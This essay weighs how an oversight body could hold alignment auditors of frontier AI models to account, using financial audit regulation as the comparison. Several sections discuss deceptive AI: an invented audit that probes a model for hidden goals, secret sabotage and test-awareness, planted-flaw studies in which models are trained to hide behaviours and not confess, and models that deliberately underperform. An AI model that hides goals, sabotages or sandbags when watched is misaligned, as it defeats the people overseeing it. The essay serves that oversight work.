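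The remaining check is ordinary liability. A court could hold an evaluator liable for fraud, and perhaps for negligence if someone relied on its report and suffered a loss. Negligence would be hard to prove. The injured person would have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care and that a careful evaluator would have acted differently. In a financial audit case, a court can compare the auditor's work with detailed professional standards, but alignment evaluators have no comparable rules on how much evidence is enough.

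## Could alignment auditors be held to account in the same way?

Alignment auditors could only partly be held to account in the same way. A public body could check whether an auditor was honest, kept proper records and drew conclusions that followed from the evidence. In most cases it could not yet tell whether the auditor had gathered enough evidence, which is the usual subject of a Part I.A deficiency.

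### Who would oversee the auditors?

Three groups of researchers have proposed such a body. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audits in areas ranging from company accounts to nursing homes and children's toys, and recommended an oversight board for AI auditors. They focused mainly on harm from systems already in use, such as biased hiring software. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) call for a board that keeps revising the standards for AI audits as the technology changes. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose is the closest of the three to the PCAOB.

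| Proposal | Powers | Funding | Protection from capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | Set the scope and standards of audits, monitor auditors and discipline them | Not specified for the board, but a central fund could pay auditors | Someone other than the developer could pick the auditor; the board could make auditors rotate and stop them from selling other services to developers |
| Manheim and colleagues | Issue and update standards, and possibly accredit auditors | Left open | Regulators, developers, auditors and the public all take part |
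| Brundage and colleagues | Set standards, accredit auditors, evaluate their work, fine them and withdraw accreditation | Several sources | Several governments appoint and remove board members, and many members come from outside AI and auditing |

The best evidence for any of these features concerns who pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomized trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when their pay came from a common pool rather than from the firm they were auditing.

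Brundage and colleagues prefer a nonprofit because it could pay more than a government agency and so compete with AI companies for staff. A government would still have the final say over its standards. Several governments would have to agree on appointments to its board, so a single administration would find it harder to remake than the PCAOB, where the SEC replaced all but one board member in January 2026. But the United States may not want foreign governments to help choose who supervises the auditors of American companies.

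Congress is considering a simpler design. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, license private auditors. AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. CAISI could revoke a license if an auditor lost its independence or used obsolete methods, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. CAISI would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and could charge fees to auditors and large developers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the draft would also pay for government experts to check audit results.

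The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It also has the government license and oversee private auditors, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the Illinois legislature passed its own requirement for outside audits shortly before the June draft came out. These bills resemble the model that *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) takes from finance, in which the law requires audits, professionals carry them out to established standards, and the government oversees the professionals.

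### A whole profession for five companies?

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) criticizes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Two of its objections also apply to the plans above.

One is about timing. The framework would require yearly outside audits, but there are no agreed ways to measure the risk that people lose control of a model, and no certified auditors. Khan expects both to take years to develop. If Congress overrode state AI laws first, there would be a gap before the new rules worked.

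The other objection is that there are only about five frontier developers. Khan thinks assessments might therefore be faster and more independent if the government did them itself. The PCAOB has more than 1,600 registered firms to supervise, but five developers would keep only a few auditors busy. It seems excessive to create a profession for so little work, along with a regulator to supervise it.

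Using government assessors would remove the auditor's financial dependence on the developer, which is a large gain. But they would have to make the same judgments, and their work would still need an outside check. Raji and colleagues give the example of NIST, the US standards agency, which tested face recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different groups. It began measuring this only after outside researchers published an audit showing the problem. The software turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

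### Standards without a test of enough evidence

A PCAOB inspector compares an auditor's work with written standards. Many of these standards would suit alignment audits with little change, including the rules on independence, supervision, skepticism and evidence that contradicts the auditor's conclusion.

The standard on evidence would be much harder to adapt. When a bank confirms a company's balance, the auditor can judge how reliable the reply is because the bank keeps its own record of the money. Nobody keeps a separate record of a model's goals. Brundage and colleagues say there is no accepted set of criteria detailed enough for these audits, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that existing frameworks for AI audits differ in scope, measures and methods.

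Manheim and colleagues would begin with broad principles and add rules that the board can change quickly. They doubt that a standard written today would still be good enough in a year. They also warn that a fixed limit on some measure of risk gives developers a reason to stay just under it.

Published tests can also end up in a model's training data, so the model may learn to pass them without becoming any safer. A company's managers can study an auditing manual too, but the auditor can still go to the warehouse and count the inventory.

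Broad principles would give the first inspectors a lot of power. Financial auditors already complain that inspection findings work like new rules. Alignment auditing has only a handful of experts, so one person's taste could become the standard.

### Files full of secrets

The PCAOB's rule on working papers would carry over best. Brundage and colleagues want a record of the procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning good enough for another auditor to reproduce the audit. Alignment auditors do much of their testing by computer, so they can save every question and answer, whereas a financial auditor can't record a walk around a warehouse as completely.

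The contents are more dangerous, though. A file might describe training methods that a rival could use, or kinds of bad behavior that the developer's monitoring fails to catch, which an attacker could use. Some current auditors also work on the developer's hardware, so the developer may hold part of the record. An inspector would then depend on the audited company for evidence about its auditor. PCAOB inspectors mostly avoid this problem because the audit firm keeps the file.

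An inspector could read the most sensitive papers at the developer's offices. A digital fingerprint of the file would reveal any later changes to it, as it would in finance. But the inspector would need a legal right to see the papers. Under the current agreement between METR and Anthropic, METR's embedded team can't show them even to the rest of METR.

### Too few audits to sample

The PCAOB reviewed about one in 28 of PwC's public-company audits in 2025. An overseer of alignment auditors could probably review every major audit, so auditors would gain nothing by guessing which ones would be reviewed. It would still have to choose which parts of each audit to read closely, and should choose some at random.

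However, readers would learn very little from a deficiency rate. If the overseer reviewed 12 audits a year and faulted three in the first year and one in the second, the rate would fall from 25% to 8%. But even if audit quality had not changed, chance alone would put one or none of the four faulted audits in the second year about 30% of the time. Readers would learn more from a description of each finding.

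A small field also makes it hard to find inspectors with no ties to the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want people to wait before moving between AI companies and audit organizations, but accept that a long wait could exclude too many experts. They suggest letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it.

### Models that change and errors that never surface

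Like the PCAOB, an overseer of alignment auditors could judge the evidence an auditor had on the day of the opinion, but it would have to work faster. On the PCAOB's schedule, it would often be criticizing an audit of a model that the developer had already replaced. Alignment auditors also have no agreed rule for how much a model must change before it needs a new audit.

Alignment audits have no equivalent of a financial restatement, which can show that an auditor was wrong. A hidden goal that an auditor missed might never become apparent, because the developer might retire the model first or the model might never encounter a situation in which the goal mattered.

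Reports of serious incidents would provide some of this information. The June draft would make large developers report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, and an overseer could then reopen the audit file. Fathom, an advocacy group that supports the FRONTIER Act, praises it for letting the government revoke a license when an auditor's work "does not hold up in the field".

The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw a food auditor's accreditation if a supplier the auditor certified is later linked to an outbreak of disease, as Raji and colleagues note. Judging auditors by outcomes makes sense for food, because people fall ill soon after eating contaminated food and laboratories can often trace the cause. Alignment failures may be rare and hard to trace, so this method would be even less reliable for alignment auditors than it is for financial auditors.

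### Publishing findings and punishing auditors

The PCAOB does not name the audited companies in its reports. With only five developers, readers would immediately guess which one a report was about, so an AI overseer might as well name it. The overseer could still protect secrets, because the public could learn a lot about an auditor from a finding such as "The auditor did not investigate three of 12 suspicious results" without learning how the model works.

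Raji and colleagues want a register of all AI audit reports, with at least a summary of each available to the public or to people whose requests are approved. Manheim and colleagues want the confidentiality agreements between auditors and developers published, so that readers know what the auditor is not allowed to say. They also want auditors to report a safety failure or a false statement even if the developer has since corrected it, because a developer that misled its auditor once may have done so elsewhere. This is stricter than the practice of the PCAOB, which keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problem in time.

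Khan identifies a gap in OpenAI's framework that an overseer could fill. Developers would decide what to remove from their public reports, and the yearly audit would not test whether they had removed too much. Khan suggests that developers file the complete reports with a regulator, and that someone have the power to settle disputes over what they remove.

Fines, censures and bars would all work for alignment auditors too, but withdrawing an auditor's accreditation would matter only if developers had to use accredited auditors. In a small field, banning one leading auditor might also leave some developers with nobody qualified to hire. An overseer could avoid this by barring only the person who led a bad audit, or by making the organization pay for another team to repeat it.

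### An invented audit that found no hidden goals

Evans leads a team that audits a new AI model before its developer releases it. The team gives the model 2,000 tasks in which it could secretly sabotage the work. An automated search flags 12 transcripts as suspicious, but the team finds no clear sabotage. Evans reports that there is no sign of hidden goals, that such goals are unlikely, and that the model would sabotage fewer than one in 10,000 similar tasks.

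An inspector should expect to find at least these records in Evans's file:

- The exact version of the model, with a digital fingerprint, its instructions and the tools it could use.
- What the team asked to see, what the developer provided and what it refused.
- A plan written before the tests, stating which hidden goals the team would look for and which results would count as a warning.
- Every test run, including those the team discarded, and an explanation of each suspicious result.
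- Problems that the developer had caught by itself. Manheim and colleagues think an auditor should worry if there are none.
- Signs that the model knew it was being tested, and any disagreements within the team.
- The draft report, the developer's comments and the changes Evans made in response.
- The reasoning that connects the results to the conclusion, and the changes to the model that would make the conclusion out of date.

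The inspector considers seven possible findings.

| Possible finding | Is it fair? |
|---|---|
| The report says the team saw all the training records, but the file shows that the developer provided only a sample | Yes. The statement is false, and no expert needs to interpret it |
| The file explains nine of the 12 suspicious transcripts and doesn't mention the other three | Yes. Nobody can tell whether the team looked at them |
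| The model wrote that it might be in a test during 300 of the 2,000 tasks, and the report ignores this | Yes. Evans left out important evidence against the conclusion |
| The tests do not support the figure of one in 10,000 | Yes. Evans would need about 30,000 independent tasks without sabotage to claim this with 95% confidence |
| The team should have studied the model's internal calculations | No, unless the plan promised it. Experts don't agree on when this helps |
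| 2,000 tasks are too few to call hidden goals "unlikely" | Nobody can say yet. No standard sets the number |
| The model later turned out to have a hidden goal | Not by itself, but it is a good reason to reread the file |

Evans made the same kinds of mistakes as Baker, who didn't record reasons, and Chen, who ignored the evidence against a conclusion. To spot these mistakes, an inspector needs to know how to read an audit file but doesn't need a settled science of alignment.

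The sixth finding is like the dispute between Adams and Diaz over ten years of sales growth, except that accountants have argued about forecasts for decades and know roughly which ones are reasonable. The inspector could fairly insist that Evans explain why 2,000 tasks were enough, but would have to accept a sensible answer.

### Having a second team repeat the audit

Brundage and colleagues suggest inspecting AI auditors by giving a second team equivalent access to the same model. A developer can save the model so that the second team can examine it months later, whereas nobody can go back to last December 31 and recount a company's inventory.

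The developer would have to save the model, its instructions, its tools and the systems that monitored it, because the second team would need them all. Interviews are harder to repeat, because the staff may have left or may remember what they told the first team. The overseer should keep the first team's conclusion from the second team so that it doesn't influence them.

An overseer could probably afford to repeat only a few audits each year. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level of assurance and $1 million or more at the next level.

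It would also have to interpret the results cautiously, because two careful teams can reach different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model has a hidden goal and each team has a 60% chance of finding it. If the teams worked independently, both would find it 36% of the time, both would miss it 16% of the time, and only one would find it the other 48% of the time.

A miss is still some evidence of carelessness. If one team in ten is careless and careless teams find only 20% of hidden goals, a miss raises the chance that a team is careless from 10% to about 18%. That is enough to justify a closer look at the team's file but not a fine.

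The second team should choose its own methods. If both teams use the same software, they will tend to miss the same things, and their agreement will prove little.

### Do auditors agree on the same evidence?

A cheaper check is to give several auditors the same file and compare their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want outside funders to pay for measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

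Alignment auditors might often disagree about the same evidence. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors saw the same conditions and disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time. In a randomized trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and more consistent. Alignment auditors could try both, although they have no equivalent of the health code to train on.

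Auditors can also agree and be wrong. If five of them call every model safe, they agree perfectly and will miss every dangerous one.

Even so, a panel of this kind could partly make up for the missing standard on evidence. The overseer could fault a judgment like Evans's only if most of the panel rejected it after reading the file without knowing what happened later. This would protect an auditor from one inspector's personal views and from hindsight. But the panel's members would often be the auditor's competitors or friends, as the reviewers were in the accountants' old peer reviews.

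### Testing auditors on planted flaws

An overseer could also test auditors by giving them models with deliberately planted flaws. Regulators can't easily plant a fraud in a real company to see whether its auditor notices.

Marks and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how well auditors would find other flaws.

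Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted 14 kinds of behavior in models, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They taught each behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. This produced 56 models. The auditor was an AI agent that questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behavior, passing if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

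The agent found the flaw in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the flawed model to continue. How the researchers had trained the models mattered just as much. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest.

Some tools made the agent worse. One altered a model's internal calculations to make it more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The models' answers often described faults the models didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. So it would be unfair to fault Evans merely for not looking inside the model. But access to a model's internals may matter for other problems. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could only question the models failed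 to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

The test was generous in one respect, because every model had a flaw and the agent was not penalized for making ten guesses instead of one. A real auditor has to recognize when there is nothing to find. An overseer that used such a test for accreditation would have to include models without planted flaws, because otherwise an auditor who always reported a problem would look excellent. The overseer would also need many models. An auditor who found 30 of 40 flaws would have a true detection rate between about 59% and 87%, which is precise enough to distinguish a good auditor from a poor one.

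The results would also help an inspector judge a real audit. Suppose Evans's team had first tried its methods on ten models with planted flaws and found the flaws in six. If the chance of a hidden goal in the new model was 10% before the audit, and the team never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4%. But six out of ten is consistent with a true detection rate from 26% to 88%, so the chance after a clean result could be from about 1% to 8%, and Evans could defend the word "unlikely" anywhere in that range.

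The weakest assumption is that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the flaws they planted may be easier to find, because narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces in a model. If Evans's team would find only 10% of real hidden goals, the clean result would lower the chance of one from 10% to about 9%, making the audit nearly useless. The starting figure of 10% is also a guess. An inspector can't prove Evans's figures wrong, but can fault a report that relies on the planted-flaw results without mentioning this problem.

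### Should auditors be safe from lawsuits?

Alignment auditors could face two kinds of lawsuit. A developer might sue over an honest report that hurt its sales or share price, or someone harmed by a model might sue the auditor who had approved it.

Brundage and colleagues fear that such risks will drive auditors away from the most dangerous models, where outside checks are most valuable. If an auditor earned $600,000 from an audit and a court later held it responsible for 1% of a $1 billion loss, it would owe $10 million, almost 17 times its fee.

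The June draft in Congress would solve this problem by making auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no exception for careless work. Immunity this broad would protect auditors more than an audit judgment rule, which requires rigor and good faith. CAISI could still revoke a careless auditor's license, but the people who were harmed would get nothing from the auditor.

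Victims could still sue the developer, because the draft leaves ordinary court remedies in place. But the developer could point to the audit as proof that it had been careful. Some people have proposed shielding developers from liability if they submit to audits. If auditors were also immune, victims could be left with nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues call this a "liability gap" and warn against giving companies broad protection in return for shallow audits.

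One proposal is a narrower safe harbor that would protect auditors who test in good faith under disclosed rules, follow established best practices, and don't misuse confidential information. A court could decide afterwards whether the auditor had met these conditions. The safe harbor would also stop developers from cutting off a researcher's access in retaliation for legitimate tests. Developers could promise much of this in their contracts without waiting for a law.

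This is a better rule than full immunity, but "established best practices" hardly exist yet for the central judgments in an alignment audit. Until they do, lawmakers could firmly protect auditors from lawsuits by developers who dislike an honest report, since those suits benefit only the developer. When injured people sue, lawmakers could cap what the auditor owes at some multiple of the fee, and lift the cap if the auditor lied or concealed evidence. Auditors would then have a reason to be careful without risking bankruptcy over one honest mistake.

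### What an overseer could punish now

Some faults are wrong under any theory of alignment, and an overseer could punish them from its first day.

Alignment auditors could be held to account for concealing conflicts of interest. Whether an auditor disclosed owning shares in the developer, or negotiating for a job there, is a question of fact. Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from directly holding shares in the developer and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Auditors could also be held to account for falsifying records. An auditor who invents a test, backdates a note or deletes an inconvenient result commits the same kind of misconduct as the KPMG staff in Britain who made up papers for inspectors.

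An overseer could also punish auditors who hide the limits on their access. Readers need to know if a developer refused to provide the training records or had the right to cut passages from the report. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, already asks evaluators to disclose such limits, so the overseer would not need to write a new rule. The overseer could also punish auditors who leak a developer's secrets, and Raji and colleagues would withdraw the credentials of those who sold them to a competitor.

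With a little more expertise, inspectors could fault auditors who ignored warnings in their own files or claimed more than their numbers supported. They could not yet fairly punish an auditor for missing a hidden goal, for choosing one reasonable method over another, or for stopping at 2,000 tests when someone else would have run 20,000.

Until a public body has these powers, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, insurers, investors and charities to pay for public assessments of auditors and their reports. The assessors could check whether a report discloses who did the work, what access they had and who could edit the report. They could not inspect the auditor's files, so they would catch an auditor who omitted the section on access, but probably not one who lied in it.

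An overseer that punished only the faults it could easily prove would give auditors a reason to perfect their paperwork, as PCAOB inspections did. Planted-flaw tests would counteract this, because an auditor can't pass them with good paperwork alone.
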